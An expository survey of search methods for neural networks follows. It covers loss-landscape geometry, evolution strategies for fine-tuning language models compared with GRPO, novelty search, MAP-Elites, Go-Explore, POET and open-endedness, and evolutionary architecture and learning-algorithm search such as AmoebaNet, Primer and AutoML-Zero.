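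Many of the curvatures they measured were close to zero, which matters because saddles can be slow to leave. For example, the loss 5x² − y² has a saddle at the origin. If gradient descent starts from x = 1, y = 0.001 with a step size of 0.05, each step halves x and increases y by 10%. The loss falls from 5 to almost zero within ten steps, then barely moves for another 40, until y is large enough to lower it noticeably. Someone watching the loss at step 30 could mistake this plateau for a minimum. As with Kaznatcheev's fitness landscapes, a stalled search may still have plenty of room to improve.

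### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Two networks trained from different random weights end up with very different weights, even if they perform equally well. Averaging their weights usually gives a network with a high loss, which seemed to confirm that each solution was in a separate basin of the loss surface.

In 2018 two groups, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues, found that a curved path between two trained networks can avoid regions of high loss. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) describes the procedure, which fixes the two networks as the ends of a curve and uses gradient descent to adjust the curve's shape until the average loss along it is as low as possible. The curve can be as simple as two straight segments joined at a bend. The paper also applies the procedure to pairs of networks that differ in batch size, optimizer, starting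 weights or other training settings.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that it is a "misnomer" to call such solutions local optima. That goes a little too far, because a low-loss path between two good solutions doesn't rule out bad minima elsewhere. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) also points out that the experiments connect typical solutions found by gradient descent, and it constructs a network with spare capacity in which some optima have no low-loss path between them. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports that earlier path-finding methods do not reliably connect independently trained networks, and proposes a new method. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) studies the question in generative models.

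### Networks that do get stuck

Some networks provably have bad local minima. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained a "student" network to copy a "teacher" of the same kind. Each network adds up the outputs of a few neurons, which each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum, or zero if it is negative. A student with at least as many neurons as its teacher can copy it perfectly, so the search has failed if it ends at a minimum with a loss above zero.

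They ran gradient descent 1,000 times at each size. When a run stopped short of the global minimum, they used exact computer arithmetic to prove that a local minimum lay very close to where it stopped.

| Neurons in the teacher | Runs trapped, student the same size | Runs trapped, student one neuron larger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

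With two or more extra neurons, no run got trapped at any size up to 20. Having more neurons than the task requires helps, but size alone does not, since the share of trapped runs rises with size when student and teacher are the same size. Even the bad minima have low loss, averaging 0.033 at 20 neurons, about 1% of the loss from always guessing the teacher's average output.

The current view is that bad local minima do not limit the training of large networks with spare capacity. No theorem establishes this for language models. The best evidence for them is that separate training runs of the same model usually end at nearly the same loss.

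### How evolution strategies work

Evolution strategies search the same weights using nothing but scores. Ingo Rechenberg's original version from 1965 was much like the (1+1) EA. The version that researchers now use on neural networks works in rounds:

1. Make N copies of the current weights θ and add random noise to each. Copy i has weights θ + σε_i, where ε_i is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve and σ sets the size of the noise.
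2. Run every copy on the task and record its reward R_i.
3. Convert each reward to a z-score, Z_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation, so that above-average copies get positive numbers and the rest negative ones.
4. Update the weights with θ ← θ + (α/N) × Σ Z_i ε_i, where α is the step size.

Evolution strategies move the weights toward the random changes that raised the reward and away from those that lowered it. They don't differentiate the reward with respect to the weights, so the reward can come from a game or from a test that a program either passes or fails. Gradient descent would need a smooth formula for the reward.

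The noise also smooths the reward landscape, because the method raises the average reward of the copies around θ rather than the reward at θ itself. Suppose a single weight x has reward x + sin(2πx), a steady climb with ripples. Hill climbing gets stuck on the first ripple. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.1 flattens the ripples by only 18%, so the local optima remain. They disappear once σ exceeds about 0.31, and at σ = 0.5 the averaging flattens the ripples by more than 99%, leaving an almost constant slope. An evolution strategy can therefore pass over obstacles narrower than its noise, but the same smoothing can hide a narrow peak worth finding.

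This advantage may shrink in large networks. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that if σ falls faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows, the update converges to the ordinary gradient, so the method stops wherever gradient descent does. If σ falls more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even on some smooth functions.

In 2017 Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies, with results comparable to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes. The work can be divided among many computers because each one needs to share only its score, and the others can recreate its random changes to the weights from shared random seeds. But the networks had at most a few million weights, and the populations were large (later papers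 give conflicting figures of 1,440 and 10,000). Most researchers assumed the method would not work for networks with billions of weights.

### Fine-tuning language models with 30 copies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied an evolution strategy to language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per round. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared the evolution strategy with reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each question and then uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. An evolution strategy varies the model's weights instead of its answers.

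With the same number of training evaluations, evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, they raised accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for the best reinforcement learning run. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers, models trained with evolution strategies never learned to produce meaningless symbols, but models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes did unless they were penalised for drifting from the original model.

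The victory over GRPO did not replicate. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues ran the same implementation on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe the gap as 3 to 4 percentage points, although their own results include one of 22 points. The two papers' Countdown results show where they disagree:

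| Model | Paper | Evolution strategy | GRPO (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The evolution strategy did at least about as well in the second paper as in the first. GRPO did far better than before, so the evolution strategy's original advantage was probably due in large part to a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, settings or evaluation may explain the change.

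Later results suggest that evolution strategies and GRPO perform about equally well. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school-level maths problems. The average score was 72.1% for the plain evolution strategy, 73.3% for GRPO and 73.5% for their improved evolution strategy, which weights problems by difficulty. *ESSAM* (2026) aims to improve the mathematical reasoning of models trained with evolution strategies by favouring weights whose neighbours also score well.

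Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. A typical weight matrix might be 4,096 by 4,096, so full noise for one copy takes 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL instead multiplies a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so it needs only 8,192. This loses little accuracy. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that at this width it adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance in a simplified model. Their variant, which needs less computation, improved on EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights, and did significantly worse in none.

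With the same hardware and time, EGGROLL trained a 1.5-billion-weight RWKV model to 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. RWKV is a recurrent network whose low memory use suits large populations. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed similarly. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-weight RWKV model from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition, but GRPO needed too much memory to be run for comparison.

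### Why so few copies are enough

Thirty random directions in a space of seven billion dimensions should contain almost no information about the gradient. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 7-billion-weight model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit it moves in the useful one. It also reports that for much of training, all 30 randomly altered copies of the model scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving.

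Their explanation is that in so many dimensions all the random changes have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Suppose it lowers each score by ten points, and a copy's direction adds or subtracts up to two. The copies then score between 8 and 12 points below the parent, but those 8 points below still point more nearly uphill than those 12 below. Averaging 30 weighted directions keeps the useful part at full strength and shrinks the irrelevant part by a factor of √30. The parent then takes a much smaller step than any copy did, so it avoids most of the loss from curvature.

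Smaller noise produced some copies that beat the parent, but training went worse because tiny changes to the weights make the score jitter, which hid the useful signal. In Dailey and colleagues' tests on a Sudoku task, adding copies increased the gain per step, but this levelled off at around 30 copies.

The (1+1) EA would have rejected all 30 copies and kept the parent. But the parent was not at a local optimum, since smaller changes could still improve it. The evolution strategy made better use of an existing slope rather than crossing a valley.

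It also started from a very good point that gradient descent had already found. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) cites evidence that the loss around a pretrained model curves in only a few directions, which would explain why most random movement does little damage. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a tiny language model from scratch, they needed big populations. With 1,048,576 copies, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per character, better than the 3.58 of a similarly sized transformer trained by gradient descent, but it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

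Irrelevant movement of the weights can also do harm. In Abdi and colleagues' Countdown run, the evolution strategy had nearly reached its best score after about 200 rounds. As training continued, its accuracy on an older test of common-sense reasoning fell by roughly 10%, while the GRPO model's accuracy stayed steady. After 500 rounds, the evolved weights had moved about a thousand times as far as GRPO's.

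### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A language model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may just do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of 99.4%. If training raises its pass@1 to 80%, the model has become much more reliable at solving a problem it could already solve.

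In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improves results when the model gets few attempts, but that with many attempts the original base model overtakes the trained one. They conclude that current methods produce no fundamentally new reasoning patterns. One possible cause is that training concentrates the model's answers on a few kinds of solution and makes rarer correct ones less likely.

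This is plausible because GRPO reinforces answers that score better than their group's average. If every answer in a group is wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will produce a correct answer in only about 3% of groups of 30, and a model that practically never solves a problem will have no correct answers to learn from.

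Researchers at Nvidia reported the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). After unusually long reinforcement learning, their model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum, which typically moves from easier to harder problems, also produces gains beyond the base model.

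A curriculum could work because easier problems can act as stepping stones to harder ones. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in ten billion attempts, which is too rarely for a success to turn up in any feasible experiment. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. In one sense the training only sharpened the model, since it could already get each step right some of the time, but for practical purposes the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

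Evolution strategies offer some evidence that the narrowing comes from the search method. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that their evolution strategy improved pass@1, kept a higher pass@k than GRPO and lost less variety. GRPO remained stronger at pass@1, so they also tried running one method after the other. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) also use evolution strategies to widen the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts, though they belong to the same group as Qiu and have a stake in the method.

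The smallest model in Qiu and colleagues' experiments scored 0.1% on Countdown before training. GRPO raised its score only to 0.5%, while the evolution strategy raised it to 14.4%. This suggests that changing the weights can produce copies that succeed where the original almost never does, although some of the gain may just be learning to give answers in the required form. On balance, the limit that Yue and colleagues found looks like a common result of current training, not an unavoidable one. It is still unclear how far better exploration can raise that limit.

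### Limits of a search over weights

A search over weights can eliminate training error and still produce nothing intelligent. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues used gradient descent to train image classifiers on pictures with randomly chosen labels, and the training error fell to zero. The networks had memorised the labels and could not classify new images. The spare capacity that helps a network avoid bad minima also lets it memorise random labels, so whether it learns something general also depends on the data, the network's design and the training method.

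Finding better weights therefore shows that a given design allowed a better solution and that the search could find it, but not that the design can support general intelligence or that lowering this particular loss leads to it.

Both methods also need differences in reward to choose a direction. If all 30 copies of a model score zero, no direction looks better than any other, even if some setting of the weights would solve the task. This often happens to agents in games with rare rewards, and taking more precise steps through weight space will not fix it.

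## Mazes and games where following the score fails

A deceptive score can hinder a search more than giving every candidate a reward of zero. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) built a maze with such a score and tried a search that ignored the score.

### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

A simulated robot has to drive through the maze and reach a goal within a fixed time. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall, and four more act as a compass pointing to the goal. A small neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT varies the network's weights and gradually adds neurons and connections.

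The obvious score is how close the robot is to the goal when time runs out. But in the harder of the two mazes, dead ends run toward the goal. A robot that drives into one gets stuck against a wall, yet it scores better than a robot that gets partway along the real route, which finishes further from the goal and leaves no descendants. The dead end is a local optimum among behaviours, and the first stretch of the real route is the fitness valley.

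Novelty search keeps NEAT as it is and replaces the score. It defines a robot's behaviour as the spot x where the robot finishes, and compares that spot with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μ_i)

Here μ_1 to μ_k are the k nearest of those other spots, and dist is the squared distance. If all the neighbours are 2 units away, the robot's novelty is 4, and if they are all 10 units away, it is 100. Robots whose novelty is above a threshold enter the archive, so later robots that return to the same places score low. Once a dead end is full of robots, another one there has almost no novelty, while a robot that gets a little way down the real route has a lot.

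Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Selection by closeness to the goal solved it in three (four, according to a later passage in the paper), and random selection in four. In the easier maze, novelty search and selection by closeness to the goal both succeeded in every run, but novelty search was about three times faster.

Novelty search succeeds partly because the maze is small and closed. A robot can finish in only so many places, so a search that spreads over the whole floor will eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, letting robots drive into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selecting robots by closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Novelty search rewarded robots for reaching new ground outside, which did not help them learn to navigate the maze.

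The result of their second task is harder to dismiss. A two-legged robot has 15 seconds to walk as far as it can, and early robots fall over. Rewarding distance favours the ones that fall furthest, which is a poor start for walking. Novelty search, which rewarded new patterns of movement rather than distance, produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the search that rewarded distance. Its best robot walked 13.7 metres, twice as far as the other method's best.

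### MAP-Elites and quality-diversity search

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search has no reason to improve a solution once it has found one. Quality-diversity search puts the score back, but lets candidates compete only with others of their own kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the simplest version, MAP-Elites. To design a fast robot, for example, it works like this:

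1. Choose a score (speed) and a few features (height and weight). Cut each feature's range into intervals, which gives a grid of cells such as "tall and light".
2. Generate some random designs, measure them and put each in its cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the faster one.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly changed copy of the design in it.
4. Measure the copy. If its cell is empty or holds a slower design, store the copy there. Otherwise throw it away.
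5. Go back to step 3.

A slow, heavy robot survives as long as no other robot in its cell is faster, and one of its descendants may be light and fast. The earlier archive of bit strings that crossed the Jump valley was a small MAP-Elites grid with one feature.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The two features were a network's total connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, as it was designed to. It also found a better single best network, even though the ordinary algorithm optimised only for performance. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four good networks, the lines often passed through distant parts of the grid, so networks of one kind had served as stepping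 stones to another. They describe these data as preliminary.

The method needs many evaluations, as Mouret (2018) notes in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Its grid also grows quickly with the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million.

### Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge offers hardly any score to follow. To earn the first points, a player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, dodge an enemy, climb another ladder and pick up a key. DQN, a reinforcement learning system, occasionally tries random actions and reinforces whatever scores. It still had zero points after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

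In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) blame the failures of earlier methods on two faults. The agent forgets how to reach promising places, and it explores on the way there, so it rarely arrives. If a ledge is 100 correct actions away and the agent acts at random 5% of the time, it will get through all 100 steps without a random action only about once in 170 tries.

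Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached in the game. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey picture, so that similar screens count as the same place, or "cell", and stores the best route found to each cell. It then picks a cell, preferring promising ones, and returns there by loading a saved state of the game. From there it takes 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that it moves in a consistent direction, and adds any new cells to the archive.

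The result is a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves identically every time. In a second phase, a neural network learns from these routes while the game adds random disturbances. The scores below are averages for the trained agents:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen cells, no saved states | 97,728 |
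| Go-Explore with hand-chosen cells | 1,731,645 |

The last figure is above the human record of 1.2 million. The hand-chosen cells, which record the room, the player's position, the level and the keys held, raised the score about 40-fold. Specifying which differences matter therefore helped far more than the search algorithm had on its own.

Reloading saved states also gives Go-Explore a large advantage, one that a household robot wouldn't have after dropping a plate. The version without saved states has to play its way back to each cell. It still beat all earlier algorithms, though with the help of the hand-chosen cells. The comparison also favors Go-Explore because part of its training took place without random disturbances, while many competing algorithms were trained with them throughout. *Go-Explore* (2019) acknowledges this advantage for an earlier version.

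In a cleaner test, a simulated robot arm earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. A standard reinforcement learning method never earned one in a billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues also tried a method that gives the agent a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells. It had the same hand-chosen cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames, but it never found the reward either. Go-Explore found it quickly for all four shelves, and the trained arm then succeeded in 99% of trials. Since the bonus method and Go-Explore used the same cells, the difference must come from remembering places and returning to them.

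### POET evolves the tasks as well

In all these searches, somebody sets the task. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) lets the tasks evolve too. POET starts with a two-legged robot on flat ground and makes new obstacle courses by randomly changing old ones. It discards courses that are too easy or too hard for the current robots and favours those least like earlier courses. Each course has its own robot, which an evolution strategy keeps improving. Every so often POET tries the robots on one another's courses, and if one does better than the course's own robot, a copy of it replaces that robot.

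Wang and colleagues trained new robots directly on three courses that POET had generated and solved, using the same evolution strategy that POET uses. The courses had wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps. Success required a score of 230, but the best of five attempts on each course scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Robots lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still.

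Training on a series of courses that led step by step from flat ground to the target worked better, but it often failed on POET's harder courses. One example suggests a reason, which is that a robot can benefit from obstacles a course designer wouldn't think to include. A robot on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping, and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET moved this copy back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. The crouching robot, trained only on flat ground for the same number of rounds, reached 309.

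POET solved at least one course in its hardest class in every run with transfers like this, but none in three runs with transfers switched off.

But these comparisons favour POET in two ways. The step-by-step training was given as many steps as POET had spent on the target course and its ancestors, but POET was training robots on up to 20 courses at once, and most of that work wasn't counted. More importantly, the target courses were ones POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

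### The case for stepping stones

Stanley, Lehman and Clune, who worked on most of these systems, argue more broadly that the steps leading to a great achievement rarely resemble it, so a search that rewards resemblance will discard them. For example, the first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and telephones. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious the objective, the less its score helps guide the search. On this view, people who want human-level AI should collect interesting things and see where they lead.

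Visitors to a website bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and one line of pictures led to a convincing skull. When researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to breed the same skull by rewarding likeness to it, the results were still terrible after 30,000 generations, because the skull's ancestors didn't look like skulls.

This is good evidence that aiming at a target can fail, but much weaker evidence that undirected search succeeds, because the researchers chose the skull only after somebody had found it. If they had picked an image beforehand, the visitors would almost certainly have missed it too. POET's courses have the same problem. People chose human-level AI as a target in advance, so the success of undirected search at finding *something* remarkable doesn't tell us much about its chances of finding human-level AI. The hard maze is the best counterexample, since its goal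 was fixed from the start, but the search could cover that maze's whole floor.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, turned the argument into a research programme. He argues that most researchers are following a manual path, inventing the components of intelligence one at a time and assuming that somebody will later combine dozens or hundreds of them. He proposes instead building an AI-generating algorithm that would learn to produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. The algorithm would have to search for network architectures and learning algorithms, and generate its own training environments. Clune considers generating environments the hardest of these tasks, and POET was an early attempt at it.

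Clune's main argument is historical. In computer vision, programmers first wrote the whole system by hand, then designed only the visual features and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let the program learn everything. Clune expects the design of AI itself to go the same way. He also calls this path "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already done it, but that is little evidence that an affordable version would work. He gives both paths a real chance of reaching general intelligence first, and only leans toward his own.

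Progress since then has not clearly favoured either path. Large language models learned most of their abilities from data, which fits the trend Clune described, but that data came mostly from human writing rather than from environments an algorithm invented.

### Deciding what counts as different

A search for new behaviour needs a definition of behaviour, which a person has usually supplied so far. Lehman and Stanley found that the details of this definition matter surprisingly little. Novelty search did just as well in the hard maze when they recorded 200 points along the robot's route instead of only the last one. It even succeeded when they divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots in a square as identical, though this took about three times as many evaluations.

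But when they defined behaviour as distance from the goal, it solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. By that measure, a robot in a dead end and a robot on the real route can count as the same. So the definition can be crude, as long as it separates the stepping stones from everything else. This is easy in a maze, where position obviously matters. It is much harder to see which features would separate promising ideas from useless ones in mathematics, and systems that evolve programs have to make a similar choice.

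*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to compare courses without choosing which features to compare. The method runs every past and present robot on a new course and ranks the results. If the ranking differs from those on earlier courses, the course probably poses a new kind of challenge. For example, a robot that walks with one leg raised ranks last on flat ground, where it wastes energy, and first among tall stumps. Because the measure uses no information about gaps or stumps, it could in principle work for any kind of task.

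POET can only choose among the tasks it can generate. The original version described each course with a handful of numbers, such as stump height and gap width, and Wang and colleagues expected its innovation to "eventually peter out" as it used up the possibilities. Enhanced POET generates terrain with a neural network and can produce far more varied landscapes, but they are still landscapes for a walking robot. Wang and colleagues pointed out in the first POET paper that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an intelligence that can write poetry, and the same is surely true of training on obstacle courses.

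Researchers use "open-endedness" to mean the ability to keep producing things that are new and worth learning from. Earlier attempts to achieve it came from artificial life, where programs compete to survive and copy themselves in a simulated world. Tierra, a system from the early 1990s, evolved parasites and then programs immune to them, but it and similar systems struggled to keep producing anything new. No artificial system is known to have kept innovating the way life has. Even if a run is still producing new things when it is stopped, it might have stalled later.

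A maze robot could also satisfy the definition of novelty just by endlessly finishing in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley admit that nobody would find this interesting.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

A person can tell at a glance that another parking spot in an empty field isn't worth exploring. Language models have read an enormous amount about what people find interesting, so they might be able to make such judgements automatically. This is the idea behind OMNI, a system that Stanley, Lehman and Clune developed with Jenny Zhang. It asks a language model which tasks an agent should learn next, given those it has already mastered. Later systems ask models to rate research ideas in the same way. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, also keeps an archive of stepping stones.)

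Such a judge improves on the hand-made measures because it can dismiss endless trivial variations without anyone defining behaviour for each new task. But its judgements may not be good. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that these agents accept the model's judgements without comparing them with what people select.

Even a perfect imitation of human taste might be the wrong guide to what an AI system should learn next. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that OMNI in effect selects what a human would want to learn next, while an AI system starts from different knowledge and learns in a different way. A task that would teach a person a lot may therefore teach the machine nothing, and vice versa. One alternative is to measure what the machine has left to learn. If several models trained on the same experience make different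 predictions about a situation, there is probably something worth learning there. This method doesn't depend on human taste, but it also gives no reason to prefer an important subject to a trivial one.

The same paper expresses doubt that today's language models have a universal sense of what is interesting, and says an open-ended system would have to recognise progress in areas that human intuition hasn't reached. This complicates the stepping-stone argument, because if people wouldn't think to select the steps that lead to general intelligence, a judge trained on human writing may reject them too. The search could then get stuck by following the judge's ratings, just as the maze robots got stuck by following distance to the goal.

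## Automated search for network architectures and learning rules

Researchers who search for better neural networks can train each design and measure how well it works, so they don't need a judge of what is interesting. The drawback is that every candidate needs its own training run. Since about 2016, several teams, many of them at Google, have searched this way for network architectures and for the rules by which networks learn.

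### How architecture search works

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) evolved networks that recognise images. Each network was a fixed stack of small modules, called cells, of two types, and they searched only for the design of each type. A cell combines its two inputs in five steps. Each step takes two earlier results, applies an operation to each and adds the outcomes. The operations come from a list of eight that engineers already used, such as a convolution, which slides a small filter across the image. There are about 3×10^29 ways to fill in the two cells, though many of them describe the same network.

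The search then works like this:

1. Train 100 networks with random cells, and record each one's accuracy on images it did not train on.
2. Draw 25 of the 100 at random and make the most accurate one the parent.
3. Copy the parent's design with one random change, either a different operation or a connection to a different earlier result.
4. Train the copy from scratch, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
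5. Remove the oldest network, even if it is the best, and go back to step 2.

Real and colleagues removed the oldest network in step 5, where most evolutionary algorithms would remove the worst, because training is noisy and a mediocre design sometimes gets a lucky score. If the worst were removed instead, a lucky network could remain for the whole experiment and fill the population with its descendants. With ageing, a design survives only if its descendants also score well when they are trained. Removing the oldest usually gave better results in small experiments, including one on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise.

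Training 20,000 networks took 450 GPUs about seven days, or 3.8 GPU-hours per network. That is little compute for training a neural network but a great deal for one step of a search. At this rate, the 131 million steps that the (1+1) EA needs to cross a six-bit gap would take the same GPUs about 125 years.

The winner, AmoebaNet-A, classified 82.8% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories. The best hand-designed network of similar size in the comparison got 81.5%. A version of AmoebaNet-A with over five times as many weights reached 83.9%, a record at the time. Evolution also found more accurate networks than random search using the same code. It found good networks faster than a search based on reinforcement learning, though both ended at about the same accuracy.

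### Random search as a rival

Other papers had claimed large advantages over random search after testing only a handful of randomly chosen designs. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested random search more fairly, using the same search space and roughly the same computing budget as DARTS, a leading method that chooses operations by gradient descent. The two tasks were classifying small images and predicting the next word in a text. Text prediction was scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates left for the next word, so lower is better.

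| Search method | Error on images | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the original DARTS paper | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, in Li and Talwalkar's own run | 2.78% | 55.9 |

Early stopping drops weak candidates after a little training. It let random search try over 700 image networks, compared with 24 in the original DARTS paper. Weight sharing takes even less compute because it trains one large set of weights that every candidate uses, so each can be given a rough score in under a minute.

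Random search results varied a good deal between runs. Six runs with shared weights averaged 2.92% error on images, and a second run on text did worse than the first, with a perplexity of 56.5. Still, random search came close to DARTS on images and matched it on text, even though it can't learn from its earlier candidates. A hand-designed recurrent network beat them all on text, with a perplexity of 54.4.

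Li and Talwalkar's result doesn't overturn the AmoebaNet result, because they worked in a different search space. But both spaces consisted of arrangements of parts that people already knew to work well, so even a random arrangement was decent. Much of the credit for the early successes therefore belongs to the people who chose the parts rather than to the search.

### Starting from the transformer

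In a wider search space, random search is no longer competitive with evolution, but good designs are also harder for evolution to find. The clearest example concerns the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets each word in a text draw information directly from other words. The recurrent networks that transformers replaced read a text one word at a time and had to carry information from earlier words forward in memory.

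*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) searched a space of about 7×10^115 designs for translating English into German, and the space deliberately included the transformer. Each run tried 6,000 candidates. When the runs began with random designs, the best network reached a perplexity of 5.23 on average, compared with 4.50 when they began with copies of the transformer. Although the transformer was in the space, the runs that started at random never got near the quality of the others.

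The Evolved Transformer scored 29.8 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. So et al. also report that it matches the original "big" transformer with 37.6% fewer weights. Google Research's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* reports that the gain was largest in the smallest models, which had about 7 million weights. Better training of the old design later closed much of the gap. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.2 for a standard transformer and 29.7 for a network chosen by random search among the parts of a larger one.

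*Primer* (So et al., 2021) gave evolution more freedom. Its candidates were programs made of basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, so the search could change the internal workings of attention. Most programs in this space are useless. Of random programs as long as the transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The search therefore began again with copies of the transformer, as before, and tested about 25,000 variants.

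Two small changes produced most of the improvement. Many transformers use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and Primer squares the result. Inside attention, it also adds a narrow convolution that blends each position with its immediate neighbours. At 537 million weights, Primer matched the quality of T5, an established transformer, with 4.2 times less computation. It matched a transformer that already included other recent improvements with half the computation. At 1.9 billion weights, it matched a GPT-3-style model on a set of language tasks with a third of the training.

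These savings are useful, but in both projects the search started from a design that people supplied and improved it a little. The search had either failed to find such a starting point by itself or had little chance of finding one.

### Evolving the learning algorithm

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve learning algorithms from scratch. Each algorithm has one piece of code that sets up the memory, one that makes a prediction, and one that updates the memory using the right answer. All three start empty, and evolution inserts, deletes and alters instructions from a list of 65 operations, most of them taught by the end of high school. The list includes no ready-made layers and no command for calculating a gradient.

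Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Even for fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method. Evolution found such programs five times as often, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. Random search found no good programs once the task required a neural network.

In one experiment by Real and colleagues, a teacher network with random weights supplied the right answers. With only one teacher, the search produced a program that had that teacher's weights written into it and solved the task without learning anything. When programs had to handle up to 100 teachers with different weights, the search produced one that learned the weights from examples by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network. Finding this program by random edits is remarkable, but the researchers had narrowed the search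 by allowing only the operations that such a network uses and fixing the length of the code in advance.

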